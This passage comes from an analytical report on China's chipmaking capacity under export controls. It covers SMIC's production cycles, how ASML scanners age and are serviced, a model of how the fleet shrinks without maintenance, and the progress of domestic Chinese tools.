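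Meeting tight overlay requirements also wastes some scanner time. Two patterns line up better if the same scanner prints both, so a fab may send each wafer back to the scanner that printed its earlier layers. The wafer then waits for that scanner even when another is free.

### Eight months from wafer to chip

SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. TSMC takes about three months on similar processes. SEMI puts the average for a very large fab at four months.

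Exposure takes very little of this time. At 275 wafers an hour, a scanner spends about 13 seconds on each wafer, so 50 exposures take about 11 minutes. The other steps take much longer, especially slow depositions and anneals, and wafers in any fab spend much of their time waiting for the next machine. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, lists longer manufacturing times among the drawbacks of multipatterning, along with lower yields and bigger dies. But the extra steps can hardly account for the whole difference between three months and eight. The rest probably comes from queues at scarce tools, repeated steps and slow packaging.

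A long production cycle doesn't lower monthly output by itself. A fab that starts and finishes 20,000 wafers a month has the same capacity whether each wafer takes three months or eight, but at eight months it carries 160,000 unfinished wafers instead of 60,000. If a finished wafer is worth $15,000, that inventory is worth up to $2.4 billion instead of up to $0.9 billion.

The larger effect of long cycles is delay. Accelerators that Huawei finishes by the end of 2026 began as wafers in April or earlier, so any line that SMIC opened over the summer came too late for the 750,000 target. Long cycles also slow down learning. Engineers can change an early step and see the effect on finished chips once or twice a year at SMIC and about four times a year at TSMC. Fabs test wafers partway through, which helps, but some faults appear only in the complete chip. Slow learning keeps yields low for longer,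 and low yields reduce the number of accelerators much more than a shortage of scanners does.

### Who else wants the wafers and the scanners

SMIC's advanced lines also make phone processors, which suit a fab with a high defect density better than accelerators do. One wafer holds about 450 phone dies of 140 mm². At a 60 percent yield, it gives either 270 phone chips or 43 good Ascend dies, enough for 21 Ascend 950s. Ten thousand wafers a month would make about 32 million phone chips a year. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC gave a relatively low share of its capacity to Ascend dies for this reason, and that the allocation could change quickly.

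They also argue that China has no strategic need for Huawei to make phone chips at home, since TSMC can still make chips for Oppo and Xiaomi. This argument makes sense for the government but is much less attractive to Huawei, which can't go to TSMC openly and would lose sales of its own phones. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei already uses shell companies to get network switches and server processors made at TSMC, which would spare SMIC some of that work.

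Other chip designers also need these production lines. Liang and Li count 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Cambricon, the best known of Huawei's Chinese competitors in AI chips, planned to deliver about 500,000 accelerators that year. The largest of these accelerators use SMIC's N+2 process, with a yield of about 20 percent. At that yield, if every Cambricon chip used one die as big as the 910B's, the plan would take about 2,600 wafers a month.

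Huawei's 950PR and Cambricon's accelerators would then take about 5,500 wafers a month together, roughly a quarter of even the lowest estimate of SMIC's capacity. That makes it hard to explain why 15 companies are queuing. Yields on N+3 may be far below the 30 percent that a defect density of 0.3 implies, and at 5 percent the 950PR alone would need nearly 20,000 wafers a month. Phone chips may also take most of the output. And with an eight-month cycle, companies competing for wafers in July 2026 would get their chips in 2027, when their plans are presumably larger. Yields and phone chips probably explain most of the shortage, but nobody outside SMIC can check how it divides its wafers.

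Scanners outside SMIC's advanced lines are already used to make other chips. According to Patel and colleagues, the DRAM maker CXMT expected to reach 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If a DRAM wafer needs 20 immersion exposures, which is a guess, CXMT would need about 50 scanners. A 28 nm logic wafer may need around 10 exposures, so moving a scanner from 28 nm to 7 nm-class work would sacrifice about five 28 nm wafers for every advanced one. The Chinese government could order that shift, but car and appliance makers would get fewer chips.

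For now, the installed scanners have enough capacity for every chipmaker. A quarter of them could support about 200,000 wafer starts a month of 7 nm-class logic, more than twice what Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027. The reported goal for 2030, half a million advanced wafers a month, would use up that slack. It would need about 208 scanners, and by the same guess CXMT, which Patel and colleagues expect to reach 490,000 wafers a month by then, would need about 80. That would leave about 55 of the 343 for flash memory and all ordinary chips. If finer processes raise the number of exposures to 80 per wafer, the advanced logic wafers alone would need about 330 scanners.

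## How do the tools wear down, and what happens without the maker's service?

Estimates of how many chips the stockpile could make assume that the scanners keep running and stay accurate, which ASML's engineers still help to ensure. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cut off much of this help. *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), reports that the bill's definition of servicing covers on-site and remote support, installation, calibration, repair, testing, fault diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on tuning the process.

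No country with a large fleet of immersion scanners has yet lost all of the maker's service, so predictions of the effects differ widely. Some analysts expect serious damage within a year, while ASML's chief executive says other technicians could take over servicing the machines.

### What ages inside an immersion scanner

ASML doesn't publish a part-by-part maintenance schedule. The intervals in the table are rough figures based on general industry practice, and heavy use shortens them.

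| Part | How often it needs work | Who can do it | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Fresh gas every few weeks, new chambers about once a year | Fab staff for gas, laser specialists for chambers | Power falls, then the scanner stops |
| Lenses and coatings | Regular measurement and correction, replacement very rarely | Fab staff for routine checks, ASML and Zeiss for repair | The image slowly gets dimmer and more distorted |
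| Water hood | Cleaning every few weeks, replacement every year or so | Trained fab staff, ASML for harder jobs | More defects, or a leak that stops the scanner |
| Wafer stages | Frequent cleaning, new wafer tables every few years | Fab staff for cleaning, ASML for replacement | Focus and overlay worsen, and a motor or cable fault stops the scanner |
| Sensors | Checks every few days, replacement when one fails | Fab staff for checks, ASML for replacement | Overlay drifts |
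| Software and calibration | Routine checks every few days, full calibration after major repairs | Fab staff for routine work, ASML for the rest | Overlay drifts, and locked functions stay locked |

The laser wears out fastest. It makes 193 nm light by firing high-voltage pulses through a mixture of argon, fluorine and neon, about 6,000 times a second. Each pulse erodes the electrodes slightly, and the fluorine attacks the chamber. A laser that fires 30 percent of the time produces about 57 billion pulses a year, and a chamber typically lasts for tens of billions. Two suppliers, ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, dominate the market for these lasers, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). A scanner can't print without its laser, but the laser is a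 separate unit, so engineers can replace its modules without touching the scanner's optics.

Lenses age much more slowly. Years of ultraviolet light make the glass slightly denser, damage its coatings and bake traces of vapour onto its surfaces. The scanner then needs longer exposures, and the image distorts. Moving the lens elements slightly can correct much of the distortion, so a lens may last as long as the machine. A lens beyond correction is hard to replace. Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's lenses, told the *Financial Times* that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, though the newspaper's sources said that Chinese buyers might be able to find Zeiss lenses on the secondary market.

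The water hood holds a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer while the wafer moves rapidly underneath. Droplets that escape leave marks, and flakes of resist from the wafer's edge get into the water and land on other dies. A dirty hood therefore raises defect density long before it stops the machine.

In ASML's NXT scanners the wafer stages float on magnets, so they have no bearings to wear out, but the table that holds the wafer does wear. It supports the wafer on thousands of tiny pins, and a speck of dirt on one pin lifts the wafer enough to blur the image and shift it sideways. Cleaning the table is simple, but Asia Times warns that removing a whole stage without factory calibration can ruin alignment that field engineers can't easily restore, and that clearing some of the resulting faults requires the vendor's software keys.

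Sensors find the alignment marks on each wafer and track the position of the stage. They drift with temperature and contamination, and calibration software corrects for this. Fab staff can run the routine checks. But according to @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous lithography engineer, the scanners also generate machine data that ASML can see and the fabs can't.

The faults that stop a scanner outright are often the easiest to diagnose. A dead laser, for example, is obvious, and a new module fixes it. But if overlay slowly worsens, the cause could be the table, a sensor, the lens or the software, and finding it takes experience, reference data and access to the machine's controls. ASML's knowledge is therefore most useful for faults that leave the scanner running.

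### Etchers, deposition tools and inspection machines

An etcher's plasma erodes the chamber as well as the wafer. Technicians open the chamber for cleaning after some weeks of use, and replace the rings and plates around the wafer after hundreds or thousands of hours. In a deposition tool, film builds up on the walls until it flakes off. The tool cleans itself between wafers with reactive gas, but its heaters, valves and pumps still wear out. If either type of tool is neglected, it first etches or deposits unevenly or produces more particles, and only later breaks down. Fab technicians do much of this work themselves, and many of the consumable parts are fairly simple silicon, quartz or ceramic parts that firms other than the toolmaker can copy.

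Inspection and measurement machines don't change the pattern, so a faulty one doesn't damage wafers directly. But their lamps, lasers and detectors fade, and the machines need regular calibration against reference samples. A fab with poor measurements takes longer to notice that another tool has drifted. Fabs also measure overlay on finished layers and use the results to correct the next exposure, so good measurements can offset a lot of scanner drift.

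Chinese fabs also have more alternatives for these tools. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC, CXMT and YMTC have replaced foreign etching, deposition and measurement tools with domestic ones, but that lithography remains a major hurdle.

### The six-month claim

Fedasiuk and Torres write in the American Enterprise Institute report that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does the work on site. They argue that the fleet could run indefinitely unless servicing is limited. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had given the same interval four months earlier and credited it to one unnamed manufacturing expert, so the two reports may share a source. CNAS adds that service may extend a scanner's life to 30 years, and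 that stopping it would "significantly degrade" the fleet within a year.

Six months is a plausible interval between major service visits, but a scanner that misses one won't necessarily fail in the seventh month. ASML's immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a spare part, according to *Lithography*, a 2024 article by Lithos Graphien for the newsletter ChinaTalk. (Lithos Graphien is probably the same person as @lithos_graphein, so the two don't count as independent sources.) Graphien assumed that the Dutch licences for spare parts would expire at the end of 2024, and expected the affected scanners to keep working well into 2025 and perhaps longer, but thought that without parts each would eventually become an "idle boat anchor".

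CNAS also writes that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance. That claim looks too strong, because independent engineers already do some of this work in Chinese fabs. Its one-year forecast could still be right about accuracy, which declines before the number of working machines does.

### Who may service what in China

The American ban on unlicensed servicing in advanced Chinese fabs covers ASML's American employees but not its Dutch or Chinese ones, so ASML could keep working in fabs that American toolmakers had to leave.

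The Dutch rules depend mainly on what ASML supplies. In September 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry clarified that ASML needs a licence to send spare parts and software updates for restricted machines already sold to Chinese customers. AJOT published the Reuters report as *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. The requirement covers the NXT:1970i, the NXT:1980i and newer models, including software and technology developed specially for them. The ministry indicated it wasn't planning further limits on servicing.

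That seems to mean that an engineer's labour, and parts that aren't specific to restricted machines, don't need a licence. ASML's written replies to the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) support this reading. Nieuwsuur had asked about five shipments in 2024 to Chinese customers that it linked to the defence industry. ASML replied that the shipments contained older, generic parts and materials that need no licence, and that it ships only goods that have a licence or don't need one.

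Lithos Graphien expects restricted and unrestricted scanners to share most spare parts. This makes limits on parts difficult to enforce, because enforcement depends on knowing which machine a part goes into. ASML can check this to some extent because it keeps track of every scanner and no Chinese company can run one in secret, according to the same article. It is less clear whether ASML can track a part after it leaves a Chinese warehouse.

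ASML is allowed to provide basic maintenance and support for restricted scanners, but not upgrades that would materially raise their performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*.

In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Netherlands intended to let the licences for scanner parts expire at the end of that year. Tweede Kamer (2024), a paper from the Dutch lower house, records a question to the trade minister about whether the report was correct. CNAS found ASML still actively servicing machines in China in December 2025, despite American pressure. In May 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, confirmed in Tweede Kamer (2026) that officials still decide licences case by case.

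The usual estimate of ASML's service revenue from China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If all of it came from the 343 immersion scanners, servicing each one would cost $3 million to $4.4 million a year, or 4 to 6 percent of its price of about $74 million. The true figure is lower, because ASML also services many dry scanners in China. Since service costs so little compared with the machine, Chinese fabs have little commercial reason to replace ASML as long as it keeps sending engineers.

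### Ways to stretch the fleet

The simplest preparation is to store spare parts. Lithos Graphien expected Chinese firms to stockpile important parts in the last months of 2024, before the licences were due to expire. Nobody has published a count of what they bought. Stockpiling works best for parts that fail predictably and keep well in a warehouse, and is less useful for faults that require a diagnosis.

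A fab can also strip some scanners for parts to keep others running. Suppose it relies on 100 scanners, and each year five need a new stage, three a new sensor assembly and two a new lens. The fab needs only five donor machines a year, because the same donor can supply a stage to one scanner and a lens to another, so the number of donors depends on the part that fails most often. A country with about 343 scanners can spare five a year. But stripping scanners doesn't work for laser chambers, since 100 busy scanners need about 100 sets a year and a used donor's chambers are already worn. Every transplant also carries the alignment risks that Asia Times describes.

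Chinese fabs have also used independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, to upgrade older NXT scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's account of a *Financial Times* report. The engineers fit and calibrate wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems from secondary markets. Some of the parts come from scanners dismantled outside China, and others from suppliers operating in legal grey zones. The work had been going on for about a year at several advanced fabs, including SMIC's.

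The fabs reportedly want better overlay, more stability and higher speed. Better stages and sensors can recover accuracy lost to wear, and perhaps bring an older scanner closer to a newer one. The upgraded machines still use 193 nm light, so the smallest pitch that one exposure can print stays the same. Many of the overlay improvements in successive ASML scanners came from new correction algorithms and extra measurements, according to Lithos Graphien, and a fab can't buy those from a scrap dealer. Since December 2024, US rules have also controlled the software keys that unlock such functions.

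People who can replace a stage and restore its alignment can presumably do ordinary repairs too, so the *Financial Times* report is evidence against the idea that the fleet would stop within months. It doesn't cover how many scanners these engineers have worked on, how often they failed, or whether the machines stay accurate for years. *War on the Rocks* argues that taking apart an EUV scanner wouldn't give Chinese engineers the maintenance skills to run it competitively. This argument is weaker for immersion scanners, which Chinese fabs have operated for well over a decade.

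This trade is hard to police. Many scanner parts are designed to be replaced, and Tom's Hardware notes that a like-for-like replacement is hard to distinguish from an upgrade, especially when a third party does the work. For example, swapping an old stage for a newer model could be both a replacement and an upgrade.

A fab can also move ageing scanners to easier work. A machine that is no longer accurate enough for the finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip may still be good enough for the upper wiring layers or for 28 nm chips. Reassigning scanners is probably the cheapest way to extend the fleet's useful life, and ASML isn't involved in the decision.

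### What the "three-year buffer" contains

In September 2026, several news outlets, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that Chinese companies had stockpiled three years' worth of ASML machines. *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), in the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報), says that CXMT and YMTC bought DUV machines in bulk to secure their next three years of expansion. The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* describes the stockpile in the same way. The three years therefore refer to expansion, not to protection against a service cut-off, though the Liberty Times headline, which speaks of three years' usage, is easy to misread.

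The buffer therefore consists of whole scanners owned by two memory makers, and it doesn't show how many laser chambers or hoods SMIC has in storage. CXMT's share may not be very large. If CXMT grows from 300,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 490,000 in 2030, and each wafer needs 20 immersion exposures (still a guess), three years of that growth would take about 20 scanners.

Uninstalled scanners also depend on ASML more than running ones do. ASML normally assembles each machine in its new clean room, aligns the optics and stages, and matches its overlay to the scanners already there. Installation is on the MATCH Act's list of services. If ASML had to leave next year, Chinese engineers would have more trouble with a scanner still in its crates than with one ASML had already set up. The crated scanners would still be a valuable source of unworn parts, but each one used for parts would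 leave one fewer for expansion.

### When foreign engineers left before

The most dramatic precedent is Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company that was preparing to make DRAM. The US government put it on the Entity List in October 2018 after accusing it of benefiting from stolen American designs. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, its Taiwanese partner UMC suspended their joint work, and Jinhua gave up its plans for volume production within months. Jinhua lost its tools, its technology partner and its suppliers almost at once, before it had a working production line. Its failure shows how much a new fab needs outside help, but it is weak evidence of how an established one would cope.

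SMIC and YMTC are better comparisons. Both had experienced staff and running factories when American toolmakers stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022. YMTC reportedly cut staff and delayed a new plant in the following months. By 2026 it was storing scanners for three more years of growth. SMIC's 7 nm-class chips appeared in a Huawei phone less than a year after the American engineers left, and its denser N+3 process reached the market two years after that. Losing American service may have slowed both companies or lowered their yields, but it didn't stop them.

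SMIC's recovery from the loss of American service doesn't show that it could manage without ASML, which kept servicing its scanners throughout. American service was the easiest for SMIC to replace because it covered etchers, deposition tools and inspection machines, for which Chinese suppliers offer some parts and replacements. SMIC also seems to have obtained American tools through other Chinese firms.

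Russian factories lost Western support after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and some still use old ASML machines. A reader's comment under Lithos Graphien's article, citing a Dutch news report from September 2024, says the factories get spare parts "mostly through China". If so, sanctioned users can keep old scanners running for years with help from a friendly country. Russia's fabs make much coarser chips than SMIC, though, so they can tolerate far larger alignment errors. They also rely on China as a middleman, and China's own fabs would need another country to fill that role.

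### A simple attrition model

A rough estimate of the fleet needs only three assumptions:

fleet = starting fleet × (1 − a)^(t − b)

Here t is the number of years since the maker's service ended, b is the buffer in years, and a is the share of the remaining scanners lost each year after the buffer ends. Stored parts and local repairs keep the whole fleet running during the buffer, so the formula applies only when t is greater than b. The table starts from the 343 scanners that Shilov reported.

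| Case | Yearly loss (a) | Buffer (b) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local engineers struggle | 40% | 6 months | 266 | 96 | 34 | 3 |
| Middle case | 20% | 1 year | 343 | 220 | 140 | 46 |
| Local engineers cope well | 10% | 3 years | 343 | 343 | 278 | 164 |

All of these rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured how quickly immersion scanners retire without ASML's service. The only available benchmark is for fully serviced machines. If they last 30 years, as CNAS suggests is possible, about 3 percent retire each year, and the rate without service must be higher. CNAS's forecast of significant damage within a year fits the top row. The bottom row is closer to the view of ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet. According to 虎嗅, he told Bloomberg that other technicians could take over the machines and that a cut-off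 would push China to build its own maintenance industry. Fouquet and CNAS both have an interest in the answer, since ASML earns money from the service and CNAS wants governments to stop it.

Even in the top row, the 34 scanners left after five years could print about 80,000 advanced wafers a month on mid-range assumptions. But all of them would have to work on advanced logic, leaving none for memory or car chips, and few governments would choose that.

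The formula also assumes that scanners fail at a steady rate, which may be wrong in two ways. First, about two-thirds of China's fleet arrived after 2022, so for several years fewer machines may wear out than a constant rate implies. Second, scanners of the same model depend on the same parts, so the buffer lasts only as long as the supply of the scarcest essential part. If the fabs ran out of laser chambers and found no other supplier, most of the fleet would stop within about a year, whatever the condition of its lenses and stages.

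### Why accuracy may go first

The attrition formula counts a scanner as either working or lost. A scanner that drifts out of alignment still runs, but it may no longer be able to make 7 nm-class chips at a reasonable yield.

N+3's lowest metal layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which allows a cut to miss its target by about 8 nm. Errors in the size of the cut and the position of the line use up part of that margin. Suppose they use half, leaving 4 nm for overlay. Suppose also that a chip has 20 cuts that need this accuracy, that errors follow a normal distribution, and that one miss ruins the die. Engineers usually quote overlay as three standard deviations, a range that covers 99.7 percent of errors.

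| Overlay (three standard deviations) | Chance that a given cut misses | Dies lost over 20 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 nm | 0.0002% | almost none |
| 4 nm | 0.3% | 5% |
| 5 nm | 1.6% | 28% |
| 6 nm | 4.6% | 61% |

ASML's overlay figure for two matched NXT:1980Fi scanners is 2.5 nm. Overlay could worsen by more than half with only a modest loss of dies, but from 4 nm onwards each extra nanometre ruins many more. At 5 nm, a wafer that would have given 43 good Ascend 950 dies gives about 31. The model is crude, since a real misalignment may slow a circuit instead of breaking it and errors on different layers aren't fully independent, but the steep rise in losses is realistic.

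The same drift that causes problems for advanced chips is almost harmless on older ones. A 28 nm chip has metal lines about 90 nm apart, so a cut can be off by up to around 22 nm, and an overlay error of 5 nm uses less than a quarter of that.

China has much more slack in the number of scanners than in their accuracy. If SMIC owns more scanners than its advanced lines need, losing one reduces output only a little, because another can replace it. Lost accuracy lowers the yield of every wafer that passes through the affected machines, which also wastes time on the etchers and deposition tools that are harder for SMIC to get. SMIC also has little accuracy to spare. Its ASML scanners already run beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields, according to *American Affairs*.

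A fab can limit the loss of accuracy by reserving its most accurate scanners for the critical cuts, sending each wafer back to the same scanner, and measuring more wafers to correct drift sooner. These methods take time, but SMIC can tolerate some delay if it has spare scanners. The independent engineers reportedly work on overlay, which suggests that Chinese fabs already consider accuracy worth paying for, even while ASML still services their scanners.

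## Can Chinese-made tools and parts replace what wears out?

China began low-volume production of its own immersion scanners in 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a little-known state-owned company, has delivered five, and that fabs have begun validating them for 28 nm chips. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025. Chinese etching and deposition tools are much further along, but nobody has shown that a Chinese scanner can do the work of an ASML NXT:1980i. China also still imports almost all of the resist that scanners need for every exposure.

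### Who builds the scanners

Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital from two state-owned shareholders. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, it has taken in engineers from two older efforts, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Aishengna planned about five machines for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027, and the first were to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

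SMEE's record is a reason for caution. According to AI Futures Project, it began work in 2002 with the explicit goal of building a Chinese DUV scanner, but in more than 20 years it has steadily sold only i-line machines, which use 365 nm light and print the coarsest layers. Its KrF model, which used 248 nm light, earned about $50 million in the early 2010s before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. An executive told Nikkei Asia that one chipmaker's SMEE scanner still didn't work properly after a year in the factory.

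Accounts of SMEE's 28 nm immersion scanner, the SSA800, contradict each other. The Asset reports that SMEE and the Chinese firm AMEC jointly developed such a machine, with more than 70 percent local parts, and that customers are validating it. The pairing is odd because AMEC is best known for etchers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* found that no fab had deployed the SSA800, and that state media had deleted a report of the scanner's success soon after publishing it.

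In November 2026, SMEE showed models of two newer scanners at a trade fair in Shanghai. According to 21世纪经济报道's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), the company claims that over 90 percent of key parts are Chinese, that the machines have processed more than 10 million wafers, and that they are available over 92 percent of the time. Both are dry scanners, one KrF and one i-line, so they can replace only the machines that print a chip's coarser layers. The 10 million wafers are also a modest total, equal to about eight years of work for one scanner if SMEE is counting each pass through a machine and each scanner prints 150 wafers an hour.

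Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, moved faster. SMIC began testing the company's immersion scanner in September 2025, and Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines to fabs by the end of that year. Aishengna's scanner is probably derived from that design, since the two companies share an address in Shanghai.

### How many replacements a year?

A fleet of 343 scanners that last 10 to 15 years needs 23 to 34 replacements a year. Aishengna's plan for 2027 would nearly meet the lower figure, but only if each new machine does as much work as the one it replaces. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap* treats 140 wafers an hour as the threshold for a high-volume immersion scanner. That is about half the 275 an hour assumed for the imported fleet, so a Chinese scanner that just met the threshold would do about half the work of an NXT:1980i.

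| Average life of an imported scanner | New machines a year at equal speed | New machines a year at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 11 | 23 |
| 15 years | 23 | 46 |
| 10 years | 34 | 69 |

Fewer scanners will need replacing over the next several years because about two-thirds of the fleet arrived after 2022. About 87 arrived before 2022, and if they last 15 years, about nine will retire each year.

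The need for replacement scanners is even smaller for AI chips alone. About 33 scanners could print 80,000 advanced wafers a month, and replacing them every 10 to 15 years would take two or three a year, or four to seven if the replacements ran at half speed. Aishengna could already supply that many. The difficulty is that these scanners do the work that demands the most accuracy.

Chinese fabs can partly avoid this problem by using the new scanners for easier jobs. A domestic scanner that takes over 28 nm work frees time on an ASML machine for 7 nm-class chips. At half speed, each domestic scanner would free enough time for about 1,200 advanced wafers a month, so 20 would free enough for 24,000. This would add little output now because China has spare scanners, but even a mediocre domestic machine would be of some use once the imported fleet starts to shrink.

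### Are they accurate and fast enough?

Aishengna has not published overlay or speed figures to compare with those of ASML's current flagship immersion scanners, which have an overlay of 2.5 nm and process 330 wafers an hour.

Press reports say that the Chinese scanner prints 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and can reach 7 nm, or in theory 5 nm, through multipatterning. This is less informative than it sounds, because any good immersion scanner can print a 28 nm chip's metal lines in one exposure and could in principle go further with multipatterning, but whether the resulting chips work depends on overlay.

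The best available clue to the overlay of Yuliangsheng's machine is that the *Financial Times* likened it to ASML's NXT:1950i, a 2008 model with an overlay of about 3 nm. If the Chinese scanner achieved 3 nm, it could make even the tight cuts on SMIC's N+3 process with very few losses. The same rough model that predicts a 28 percent loss of dies at 5 nm predicts a loss of only about 0.1 percent at 3 nm. But a design can resemble the NXT:1950i without matching its accuracy. Overlay error also normally grows when a wafer moves between two different kinds of scanner, because each distorts the image in its own way.

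In December 2025, the Chinese toolmaker SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a dry KrF scanner with a specified overlay of 15 nm, six times ASML's figure for its immersion machines. KrF layers tolerate larger overlay errors, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that immersion-grade accuracy is a big step for the engineers who came from SMEE.

A few good test wafers would not show that Chinese-made tools can replace the ones that wear out. JP Morgan's analysts, quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that volume production depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. In *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), the consultant Paul Triolo similarly distinguishes delivering a machine from keeping it running round the clock for a year.

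Chinese chipmakers were long unwilling to do that testing. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine" in its fab. They had a commercial reason to refuse, because each hour on an unproven scanner risks wafers that an ASML machine would have printed correctly. But without production wafers, the toolmakers could not find out what was wrong with their machines. The tests at SMIC and the deliveries to three chipmakers suggest that chipmakers are now more willing to try them. Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025, China has required new fab capacity to source at least half its equipment domestically.

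### Etching, deposition and inspection

SMIC's advanced output seems to depend more on the supply of etchers, deposition tools and inspection machines than on scanners, and Chinese suppliers have gained most in those areas. Domestic firms supplied 35 percent of the equipment Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association reported by Tom's Hardware. Beijing's target was 30 percent.

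| Type of tool | Domestic share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |
| All equipment | 35% |

Naura, which makes etching and deposition tools, became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker in 2025, ahead of KLA. SiCarrier introduced about 30 tools at a trade show in March 2025, covering etching, deposition, measurement and testing. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a report that YMTC, which bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 controls, is moving towards fabs equipped mostly with Chinese tools.

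These percentages cover all new equipment, including tools for 28 nm and older lines, so the domestic share on a 7 nm-class line is probably lower. Nikkei Asia reported in 2025 that SMIC and CXMT had both suffered significant yield losses from domestic equipment but were still using it. Even a small increase in defects matters for large dies. If Chinese tools raised SMIC's defect density from 0.3 to 0.4 per square centimetre, the yield of a 400 mm² die would fall from 30 to 20 percent, and SMIC would need 50 percent more wafers to make the same number of Ascends.

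Chipmakers can help Chinese toolmakers catch up with foreign ones. A Naura engineer told Nikkei Asia that customers share the settings and data from their foreign machines so that local suppliers can tune their own. This works better for etchers than for scanners, because a fab can run a Chinese etcher beside an American one, compare the results, and move only the easier steps to the Chinese machine. SMIC can replace its etchers gradually, and it already owns many of the foreign machines it would copy from.

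Inspection is the weaker area. Chinese toolmakers started from almost nothing, so a quarter of purchases is a large share. But fabs need accurate measurements to correct overlay on ageing scanners, and a domestic inspection tool that misses small errors would make every other tool look better than it is.

In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software firm Empyrean described China's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak". They were arguing for state-led consolidation, so they had a reason to stress the industry's weaknesses. The merger of rival teams at Aishengna is the sort of change they wanted.

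### Lenses, lasers and resist

Many of the critical components in Aishengna's scanners come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to supply delays. Building the 20 machines planned for 2027 therefore depends on Japanese parts continuing to arrive or Chinese suppliers catching up within about a year.

Lenses are probably the hardest part to replace, because Zeiss supplies them only to ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them. According to The Asset, SMEE's scanner gets its optics from a company in Changchun and its wafer stages from Beijing U-Precision. AI Futures Project notes that many such suppliers grew out of university and state research programmes and have little experience with commercial production.

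Lasers look more promising. Analysts at the bank UBS, whose forecast TrendForce summarises, point to a surge in Chinese patents on light sources and laser subsystems, though patents are better evidence of effort than of performance. A good Chinese laser would be especially useful because the laser wears out fastest and sits in a separate unit. In principle, a fab could attach one to an ASML scanner, if the scanner's control software accepted it, and extend the life of the imported fleet without needing a Chinese lens.

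Resist is a different problem because fabs use it up. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of the market for immersion-grade resist (James 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). Japan is the main foreign source. A wafer that needs 50 immersion exposures needs 50 coats of resist, so 80,000 wafers a month take about 4 million coats. At one or two millilitres each, that is only 4,000 to 8,000 litres a month.

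Resist usually lasts months, not years, even under refrigeration, so although the volume is small, a fab can't build up a ten-year reserve as it can with scanners. If Japan stopped selling immersion-grade resist, Chinese fabs would probably run short long before their scanners wore out. Chemical companies can reformulate resist much faster than engineers can design a lens, but each new formula still has to perform well in the fab, where a slightly uneven coat raises defect density on every layer.

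### The EUV effort

Reuters reported in December 2025 that China also has a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine has generated EUV light since early 2025 but has not made a working chip. Its builders, who include former ASML engineers, reportedly used parts from older ASML machines and from Canon and Nikon scanners. Beijing wants it to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic.

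Light source power is one of the remaining gaps. A team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, against roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. A scanner with a sixth of the power would need longer exposures and so process far fewer wafers an hour.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and the department has published no evidence, according to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. They argue that even a complete machine would teach Chinese engineers only about components and some design choices. It wouldn't give them ASML's network of suppliers or the experience of making thousands of processes work together. The argument is convincing for production at scale but less so for research,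 where a working machine could save years of trial and error.

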